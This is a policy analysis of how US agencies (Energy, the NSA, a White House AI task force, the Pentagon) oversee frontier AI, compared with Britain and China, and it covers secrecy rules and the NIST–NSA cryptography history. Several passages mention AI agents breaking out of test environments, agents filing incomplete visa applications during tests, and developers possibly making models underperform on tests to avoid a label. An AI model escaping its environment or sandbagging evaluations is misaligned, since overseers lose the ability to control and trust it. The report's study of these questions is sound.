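The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, the largest government programme that resembles a national AI project. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The energy secretary is responsible for carrying it out, and its leader is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM.

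Its main component is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories. Researchers would use the data to train scientific models, such as a model of how a new alloy behaves. AI agents would then propose experiments, robots would carry some of them out, and the results would go back into the models. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and engineering within ten years.

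Most of the AI expertise comes from companies. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Nvidia and Oracle are also partners in Solstice, a planned supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 chips of an earlier generation and used it to train Grok 3. Solstice could therefore train a large general model, though companies have since built much bigger data centres.

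The order provided no money. The department announced $320 million of investments in December 2025, and later reporting put the whole programme at over $5 billion. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific challenges in areas such as nuclear energy, fusion and critical minerals. The first months produced mainly agreements, plans and grants. The order set a target date of 21 August 2026 for showing that the platform could work on at least one challenge, but a single demonstration would be weak evidence that the programme will meet its ten-year goal.

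Building AGI is not one of the mission's goals, and the mission gives the Department of Energy no authority over the companies' own models. It also has no system for deciding when a general model is too dangerous to train. If the government wanted to build frontier models, though, the department would already have agreements with the leading companies, a growing stock of chips and a senior official in charge of AI.

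### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA its central role. In May, Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. That version would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order set the period at 30 days.

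The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the process. The departments of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber agency, CISA) had 60 days to design it. They first had to create a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials.

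The wording is somewhat unclear about what the director decides. "Such a determination" could refer just to setting the threshold, which is the subject of the previous sentence. Most commentators think it also covers designating each model, and the rest of the order names nobody else to make that decision.

A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power companies that want to fix their software before hackers get the same tool. The developer and the government would choose these partners together. The government's access period does not have to come immediately before public release, although some news reports say it does.

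NIST has only a consultative role. The three departments had to consult it, through the commerce secretary, when they designed the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the threshold. The May draft would have let the departments consult NIST's director directly. The order does not mention CAISI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

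The NSA leads on judging AI models, while civilian departments do much of the work of protecting the public from AI-assisted hacking. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, a task that Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) singles out as notable. CISA was to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and help places such as rural hospitals and small banks get better tools.

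The order rules out a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. But a company cannot refuse to be assessed, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued on the day of the signing. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The label carries no legal penalty, but it could matter to a company that wants federal contracts or has nervous customers. The company would have no obvious way to contest the label because the benchmark is secret.

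### Should the NSA judge the models?

The case for the NSA rests on its expertise. Its staff break into foreign computer systems and protect the government's most sensitive ones, so they can tell a minor bug from a weakness that a foreign intelligence service would pay millions for. They also have secure buildings for running the tests. Secrecy helps keep the results accurate, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wanted to avoid the label. Biden had already asked the NSA in 2024 to build classified cyber tests. The main changes in 2026 were that the NSA's director gained the power to decide and that a civilian institute was no longer the companies' main contact.

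The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. Nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed a new kind of attack, a dangerous model could pass without a label, and the people who wrote the test would be responsible for noticing. The criteria for trusted partners are also unpublished, so a hospital company that was turned away could not tell why.

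The federation proposes two remedies. First, the Pentagon would choose outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have the necessary clearances and take no money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

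The second proposal would cost little and reveal little to an enemy. The first is weaker than it appears, because the proposed assessors are independent of the companies but not of the government. The Pentagon sponsors most of them, and another candidate on the federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works for the NSA. These assessors might catch technical errors, but they would find it hard to tell the NSA that its whole approach was wrong. CAISI would be a more independent reviewer, provided its staff had the right clearances.

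De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some review before release is reasonable but wants the rules to be public, as they are for export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits above which encryption or computer hardware needed a licence, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly publish a rough screen for AI, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The screen would catch some harmless models, but developers could at least plan for it.

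Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the departments finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not disclose its contents. On 27 August, DiMolfetta (2026) described the ambitions of the NSA's deputy director in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The public therefore can't tell how many models the NSA has tested or whether any has received the label.

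According to De Mooy, in the eight weeks after Trump signed the order, an export control order led to a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models, and OpenAI spent two weeks releasing GPT-5.6 only to selected users. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, administers most export controls on commercial technology. The new NSA process was voluntary, but this older civilian power could keep a model off the market. Officials designed it to keep technology from foreigners, and it is poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe.

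The NSA has also continued its advisory work in public. On 2 December it issued a joint statement with CISA and the national cyber director's office about weaknesses that AI companies had discovered in cryptography, the codes that protect digital communication. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the three had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate, widespread threat. NIST, which publishes encryption standards for civilian agencies, did not sign the statement, although it once competed with the NSA for control of this field.

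### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. The force coordinates policy and does not train AI models. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton has three vice chairs, each with a committee:

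| Vice chair | Main job | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael | Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce or Energy, the two civilian departments with the most experience testing and building AI systems. Kupor's job is also surprising, because the personnel office mainly manages the federal workforce, and CISA normally protects power grids and banks from hackers.

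The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It ends on 12 February 2027. The final report to Trump is supposed to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of regulating too much. The task force also asked the president's outside science advisers for a separate risk study covering cybersecurity, biological dangers, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will lead the study. He had campaigned against the 90-day review in the May draft, so he is unlikely to favour long government checks.

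The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its most practical work is an incident-reporting system that Michael is developing, through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. The group is also considering whether to make these reports compulsory.

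The need is fairly clear from events in the second half of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments. The disclosures often came weeks or months later, in some cases only after outside researchers found out (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). In one case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. Clayton said that officials immediately told the company to help those affected, patch its systems and prevent it from happening again. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in an interview described by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

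Clayton has less power than the comparison with a police officer suggests. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Justice Department's own task force, created in November, works with Clayton's. Companies may still do what he asks because he speaks for the president, but he would need other agencies to punish one that refused.

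The task force also oversees the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and leading AI companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to aim to have independent board members review their compliance by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Under this plan, the companies choose and pay their own auditors. The government would get evidence about safety without needing many testers of its own, but it would depend on people the companies can replace.

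Clayton's appointment has extended an intelligence chief's influence well beyond foreign spying. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that he now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. His background partly explains the choice. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and he has cited that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Trump may have wanted a former regulator he trusted rather than an intelligence agency, in which case the arrangement could change with the next appointment. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

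### The Pentagon

The Defense Department is mainly a customer for frontier models. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models. Large purchases give the department influence over how companies adapt their products, though its dispute with Anthropic showed that a supplier may resist. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, one contributor argues that what governments and businesses buy over the next three years will determine which AI providers operate at scale.

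Authority within the department has become more concentrated. The digital office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under Michael, who also oversees DARPA. He is therefore responsible for buying AI, funding AI research and, through the Super Intelligence Force, designing the system by which companies report accidents. This gives him unusually complete information, but it also means that the official who wants the armed forces to adopt AI quickly will help decide which failures the government hears about. The NSA reports through a separate undersecretary for intelligence.

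The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study the path towards more advanced AI, including AGI, compare American and foreign progress, and propose a policy for adopting and overseeing such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the act does not authorise it to build anything. Congress has not given any civilian department a similar order to plan for AGI, so the military's plan may be the most detailed one available if a president decides to start a national AI project.

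### Britain and China

Britain has kept frontier model testing in a civilian ministry. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. At the same time, the government announced that the institute would work more closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory and form a joint team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. By December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

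The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helps the institute with cyber risks. This gives Britain the same kind of expertise that the NSA offers, but GCHQ advises while the civilian institute runs the tests. The arrangement is good evidence that a government can use its intelligence agency's knowledge without giving it the lead. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the two disagree, because neither can block a model. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and Parliament has not passed a law requiring them to.

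The science department also has a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies, and it funds a public supercomputer for researchers. The Ministry of Defence has its own centre for military AI. If Britain began a national AI project, the science department would be the natural place for it, though its budget is far smaller than what American companies spend on a single data centre.

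In China, the Communist Party sets the direction and several ministries carry it out. The party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, decides broad research priorities, and the science ministry handles its administrative work. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI adoption across the economy. The industry ministry oversees chips and manufacturing.

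Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, a party office that also acts as a government agency, has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. American agencies lack this power. The Chinese rules are mostly about content, including political content, so the assessment might not detect a model that could escape its developers' control. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a network to represent the country in international work on AI safety, but it has no power over companies.

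The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and runs its own AI programmes. In 2024 it broke up the force that handled cyber and space operations and created separate cyberspace, aerospace and information support forces. It gets much of its AI from universities and companies, some of them private. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so officials could probably get a copy of a company's model without nationalising the company.

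The best-known Chinese models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the state has not publicly merged into one project. China's arrangement is therefore less centralised than Americans often assume when they call for a Manhattan Project to match it. But the ministries and the army both answer to Xi, who could quickly combine their work, though outsiders would struggle to tell if he had.

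### Which way powers have moved

Since 2024, American powers over frontier models have moved towards the security agencies, while most of the new scientific work has gone to the Department of Energy. The title of *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from China's Fudan University, sums up its view of the June documents. The Department of Commerce is no longer the main contact, but it still has a stronger legal power than any of the agencies that overtook it.

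| Power | Who held it in December 2026 | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are dangerous cyber tools | NSA director | The label is, early access isn't |
| Other testing of new models | Mainly CAISI | No |
| Restricting exports of technology | Mostly Commerce | Yes |
| Coordinating federal AI policy | Super Intelligence Force | No |
| Designing the incident reporting system | Pentagon undersecretary | Not yet |
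| Acting against companies that break the law | FTC and Justice Department | Yes |
| Supplying AI for government science | Energy | No |

These powers would not amount to a national project even if one agency held them all. No department has orders to train a frontier model or to plan how it would absorb the companies' researchers, and none has the specific power to stop a training run because the model might escape control. The June benchmark measures hacking ability, which is only part of that danger, and the accord leaves the rest to the companies and their auditors.

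The June order also says that a developer may give "the Federal Government" access, but it doesn't name the agency that would run the model or look after any weights the government received. Several agencies are interested, which could lead to a custody dispute like the one over atomic bombs. The task force could recommend a custodian by February, but a future president could unilaterally reverse that choice unless Congress put it into law.

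## How much each arrangement would keep secret

Any agency that held a frontier model's weights would almost certainly keep them secret. The choice of agency would matter more for whether outsiders could see other information, such as the project's safety tests and cost. But it would only partly determine this, because most American secrecy rules apply across the government and depend on what the information is about.

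### The rules each agency would bring

Ordinary classification works in much the same way in every agency. An official with authority from the president decides that releasing some information would damage national security, then marks it confidential, secret or top secret. The Energy Department's regulations apply the same government-wide order, from 2009, as the Pentagon's. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, so a company's private research is outside the system until the company works for the government. The order also forbids officials to classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security, but they could easily argue that research on superintelligence is clearly related to it.

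Special access programmes add restrictions to classified work, such as a list of the people allowed to know about it. The defence secretary, the energy secretary and the director of national intelligence can create one, but the commerce secretary can't. The Pentagon can keep even the existence of such a programme secret. The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and the air force did not admit that it existed until 1988.

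Agencies differ most in how they answer requests from the public. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Every agency can withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets. The NSA has much broader protection, because a 1959 law exempts it from any legal requirement to disclose its activities, organisation or number of employees. If the NSA ran the project, it could refuse a request for an unclassified staff list, while the Commerce Department would need a narrower reason to refuse. But a civilian project run by contractors could also be hard to examine, because the Freedom of Information Act generally doesn't cover records that a company makes and keeps for itself.

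The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) provides that, in every department, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, preferably before it awards the grant. Officials therefore cannot invent informal restrictions for unclassified science unless a statute allows them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that the policy and its cover memorandum still left the administration a loophole.

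National Security Decision Directive 189 would protect only part of a national AI project from secrecy. It covers fundamental research, which it defines as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A university study of how neural networks learn would qualify, but training a frontier model probably wouldn't, because companies already treat their methods as trade secrets.

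### Could Restricted Data cover AI?

Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that Congress made automatically secret in 1946, could not cover AI in general without a new law. Its definition covers only nuclear weapons, materials and energy, so a method for training a language model falls outside it, even if the Energy Department invents the method.

Restricted Data could still include what a model produces. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it derived them from public sources. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which the government sued *The Progressive* magazine over an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public information and interviews, but the government argued that the danger lay in combining the ideas. A judge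 temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

Zhang and Henderson also suggest that the weights themselves might be Restricted Data if anyone could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. They think this is more likely for a model whose weights are public, because its users can remove filters. A company that keeps the weights private can filter the answers, so perhaps only the forbidden answers would be secret. No court has settled this.

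The choice of agency could affect secrecy indirectly. If the Department of Energy trained a general model on its warhead designs, it would probably have to treat the whole model as Restricted Data, and biologists without nuclear clearances could not use it. The department could avoid this by training only a separate copy on the weapons data.

The executive branch could not easily stretch the definition of Restricted Data to cover more information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* describes how Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to change the law to let officials restore some weapons information to the category after removing it. If a secretary needed Congress to change the law for nuclear weapons data, he would surely need it to do so for AI.

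The government also has weaker ways to control private research. It can write secrecy into a contract, restrict exports, or order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a U.S. House committee report, examines the power to issue these secrecy orders. In 1978 the NSA obtained one against George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had designed an encryption device, but officials withdrew it after a public outcry. AI companies could avoid such orders by not applying for patents.

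### Weights, methods, safety findings and budgets

A project could be open about some things and closed about others. The table shows what each type of agency would probably do by default. These predictions are based on how the agencies treat similar work, and a president or Congress could order something different.

| | Defence | Intelligence | Energy | Commerce or a science agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
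| Frontier weights | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Research methods | Publish basic research, keep frontier training secret | Keep most secret | Publish more from science laboratories than from weapons laboratories | Publish what contracts with companies allow |
| Safety findings | Share with contractors and cleared officials | Keep those that could be used against rivals | Share with developers and publish some | Publish most, without dangerous details |
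| Existence and budget | Public, unless in a special access programme | Possibly secret, with only a combined budget total | Public, with some classified parts | Public |

The secrecy of model weights depends least on which agency runs the project. Even Chessen and Martell, who argue for a public, civilian project, say that the most expensive models will be national assets that need protection from theft. But an intelligence agency and a civilian agency have both given away useful software when they saw little danger in it. In 2019 the NSA released Ghidra, a tool for working out what a program does, and let anyone read and change the code. In 2023 NASA and IBM released the weights of a model for satellite images.

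Agencies have more choice about methods. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the invention secret until 1997. American academics discovered the same ideas and published them from 1976, and secure internet shopping came to be based on them. But military involvement does not always lead to secrecy. The Pentagon funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and its designers published their work. AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, from an association of research universities, reproduces a Pentagon memorandum that reaffirmed the 1985 directive for research done under contract.

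Moving frontier AI into a civilian department might not make its methods much more open either. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. A department that hired such a company would have to protect the company's trade secrets or pay for the right to publish them.

The choice of agency would matter most for safety findings, because one agency may want to exploit a flaw that another would want fixed. The NSA reportedly knew for more than five years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used to break into computers. It told Microsoft only after losing control of a tool that exploited the flaw. In 2017, North Korean hackers used the leaked tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An intelligence agency that discovered a reliable way to make AI models ignore their safeguards would be tempted to keep it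 secret for use against Chinese models. A civilian tester would have less reason to keep it secret, but might still delay publication until developers had fixed the problem.

A project's existence and budget are the easiest things to disclose. The United States kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, its spy satellite agency, officially secret from 1961 to 1992. A frontier AI project would be harder to hide, since its data centres would use as much electricity as a city and foreign satellites could photograph them. The government might still keep some of the project's purpose secret. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their models on its classified networks. The public does not know what the armed forces do with those models.

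### The contest over computer security

The closest historical test of whether a civilian agency would be more open is the contest between the NSA and the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) over who would set the rules for protecting the government's unclassified computers. The two had worked together since the 1970s, when the bureau adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on an IBM design. The NSA advised shortening the key and changing part of the cipher, and it didn't explain the second change. Outside researchers suspected sabotage. The shorter key did make the cipher easier to break, but years later the researchers learned that the unexplained change had protected it from an attack they hadn't known about.

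In September 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA the lead on telecommunications and computer security. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the defence secretary responsible for carrying out the policy. It named the NSA's director "national manager", with authority to review and approve all security standards. The commerce secretary could issue standards only if a steering group approved them, and that group included the defence secretary and the head of the CIA but no one from the Commerce Department. The directive also covered unclassified information whose loss could harm national security, and encouraged companies to protect similar information of their own.

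In 1985 GAO, the congressional audit office, complained that the directive did not divide duties clearly between the Pentagon and civilian agencies. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, signed the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. Officials visited companies that sold access to databases of news and technical articles, and asked about their foreign customers. Librarians and publishers feared that a military agency would soon control information that had never been secret.

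Congress responded with the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which Reagan signed in January 1988. It made the standards bureau responsible for protecting sensitive information on unclassified federal computers, but left classified systems and most military and intelligence systems outside the bureau's authority. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines, but only as far as it judged them suitable. The act gave agencies no new power to withhold records from the public or to restrict privately owned information. EPIC, an American privacy group, writes on its page *Computer Security Act of 1987* that Congress thought it inappropriate for a military intelligence agency to control the spread of unclassified information.

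The NSA could still influence the result. It had a guaranteed seat on the bureau's advisory board, and agencies had to send it their security plans for comment. In March 1989, the NSA and NIST signed a memorandum of understanding. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) quoted NIST's acting director as saying that it "provides a structure for discussions" when security and civilian interests conflicted.

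Under the memorandum, a working group with members chosen equally by NIST and the NSA had to review NIST's security techniques before the public saw them. If the group could not agree within 60 days, either agency could take the dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could go on to the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was settled. The law had given the final decision to NIST, the civilian agency, but the memorandum let the NSA delay any standard it disliked. A 2010 version dropped the rule against acting during a dispute but kept the review before publication.

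Even the division of work between NIST and the NSA was partly secret. In a 1991 bulletin, NIST told civilian agencies that a classified presidential directive set out the NSA's responsibilities for national security systems.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The most serious failure came from Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random-looking numbers. Encryption software uses such numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

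The method uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator calculates sP and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as the new s. It then calculates sQ with the new s and outputs the horizontal coordinate of the result, with 16 bits removed.

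Someone who chose the points could secretly know a number d for which P = dQ. After seeing one output, that person could try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover sQ. Multiplying this by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. The person could then predict every later output. Without d, calculating sP from sQ would be far too difficult.

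The NSA proposed the method and supplied the points P and Q. Researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005, while an industry committee was preparing a standard, and others showed in 2006 that the outputs weren't properly random. NIST approved the method anyway in 2006. It added a procedure for choosing different points, but any company that wanted NIST to certify its product had to include the NSA's original points. Discarding more bits would have corrected the outputs and made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST agreed.

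In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), one document said that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard containing the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm. NIST quickly advised against using the algorithm and removed it from a draft of the standard in April 2014. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* dates the final revised standard to June 2015. By then, more than 50 certified products had included the algorithm, and the security company RSA had made it the default in some versions of a widely used software library.

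NIST asked outside experts to find out what had gone wrong, and their individual reports appear in NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Nobody has publicly shown that the agency knew d. But Felten found that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment", and his explanation would apply to many civilian agencies:

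- NIST had nobody on its staff with expertise in elliptic curves, so it trusted the NSA, which had a great deal.
- Its few cryptographers had many other projects, and spent their time on the parts of the standard they understood best.
- Some companies had started to use the industry committee's version while it was still a draft, which later became an argument against departing from it.
- NIST asked whether it believed there was a trapdoor. It should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one.

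NIST itself told the experts that it had avoided bigger changes partly because the Defense Department was already using the method.

It was reasonable for the law to require NIST to consult the NSA, since the agency's advice had improved earlier standards. But NIST was wrong to follow advice it couldn't check from an agency that also spied on encrypted communications. Even the investigation depended on the NSA, which had to review its correspondence with NIST before NIST could give copies to the outside experts.

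Civilian leadership did make the standard more open. NIST published the method, so outsiders could find its flaw, and many cryptographers avoided using it. An NSA standard for classified systems might never have had that outside scrutiny. But publication alone did not make NIST act in the seven years between its approval of the method and the Snowden disclosures.

NIST had done much better with the Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES. From 1997 to 2000 it held a public competition in which teams from several countries attacked one another's designs, and it chose one by two Belgians. NIST reached a sound decision under the same law when its reasons were public and it had many independent experts to consult. A civilian AI project that relied on the NSA's threat assessments or classified cyber benchmark would need the same independence. It should have its own cleared specialists,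 with the authority to reject the NSA's advice and record why.

### Public trust and the danger of helping rivals

Chessen and Martell argue that people adopt a technology when they understand its risks and believe the benefits are greater, and that secret development would leave them unable to judge either. They write that this would probably lead to heavy regulation and slow adoption, wasting much of AI's value to the economy. They also consider a secretive, centralised project undemocratic because it would concentrate power in a few hands.

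This argument is strongest for systems that the public will use or be subject to, and weaker for a military model that civilians will never use. A patient might reasonably want to know how a medical model performed in tests, and independent scientists might find errors that its developers missed. Trust also depends on more than publication. People rely on aircraft whose software they will never read, partly because independent investigators publish reports on crashes.

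One objection to open publication is that it helps rivals militarily. The 1985 directive acknowledged that the Soviet bloc was using American technology to strengthen its armed forces. But it also cited a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson, which found that universities and open scientific communication had been only a minor source of the leaks. The directive warned that the problem could grow as universities, companies and the government worked together more closely.

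The Pentagon now takes that danger more seriously. In January 2026 its research chief, Emil Michael, announced measures against foreign influence and theft (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). The department later ordered some universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August and end problematic ones, or risk losing future research money. Such orders can discourage cooperation even when no results are classified.

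The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than it was for physics in one respect. A Soviet engineer who read an American physics paper still needed years and a factory to turn it into a weapon. A Chinese laboratory that read about a way to train models with half the computing power might use it within weeks, because it already has the chips and the staff. But rivals often find such methods for themselves, so secrecy may delay them by only a few months. That delay could be worthwhile in a close race, but it would not justify decades of classification.

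Safety findings deserve different treatment, since the United States would benefit if Chinese developers also avoided losing control of their models. Some findings would still help attackers, however. Software researchers handle a similar problem by privately telling the manufacturer about a flaw and publishing it later, often after 90 days. A national project could adopt a similar deadline, with extensions for flaws that nobody could yet fix. Someone outside the project should decide on extensions, because a project head would be tempted to withhold results that were merely embarrassing.

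## How each would handle safety

A project is safe only if its staff find dangers, report them to someone who can act, and stop in time. Whether they do depends largely on how much pressure their leaders are under, whether the testers depend on the builders, who can halt the work, and what happens to people who object. Defence and intelligence projects would probably feel the most pressure, since their leaders would think constantly about rivals. But civilian managers have deadlines too, and in the American nuclear programme both military and civilian managers have a mixed safety record.

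### The fight over safer bombs

For most of the Cold War, civilian laboratories designed nuclear weapons and the armed forces held them. Both wanted a bomb that would always work on the president's order and never explode without it. Commanders tended to worry more about the first requirement, and some laboratory engineers came to worry more about the second.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each roughly 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute with minor damage and the other broke apart (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). The physicist Sidney Drell later concluded that a single switch, which happened to stay off, had prevented a full nuclear explosion. A former Sandia engineer knew of more than thirty incidents in which the same kind of switch had moved by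 accident.

In the early 1960s the weapons laboratories, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the White House wanted coded locks on the bombs stationed with NATO allies, so that nobody could use one without permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Jack Howard of Sandia remembered officers telling him that his lock was an interesting solution to a problem they didn't have. President Kennedy ordered the locks anyway in 1962. The commanders had some reason to worry, because the batteries in early locks could run down without warning and leave a weapon unusable. A safety device on the W-47 submarine warhead worked so badly that the navy had to replace all the warheads.

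Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent the numerical safety limits for nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 March 1968. Two bomber crashes had prompted the limits, one at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and the other near Thule in Greenland less than two months before his letter. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered radioactive material.

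Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the wording. Before a weapon received the signal that begins the arming process, the chance that faulty parts would cause a nuclear explosion could not exceed:

- 1 in 1 billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and use;
- 1 in 1 million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a crash.

Earlier requirements often set a limit of one in a million without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. A per-weapon limit would allow a combined risk of about 1 in 100 across 10,000 weapons. Walske's lifetime limit would allow a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the same stockpile from normal storage and use.

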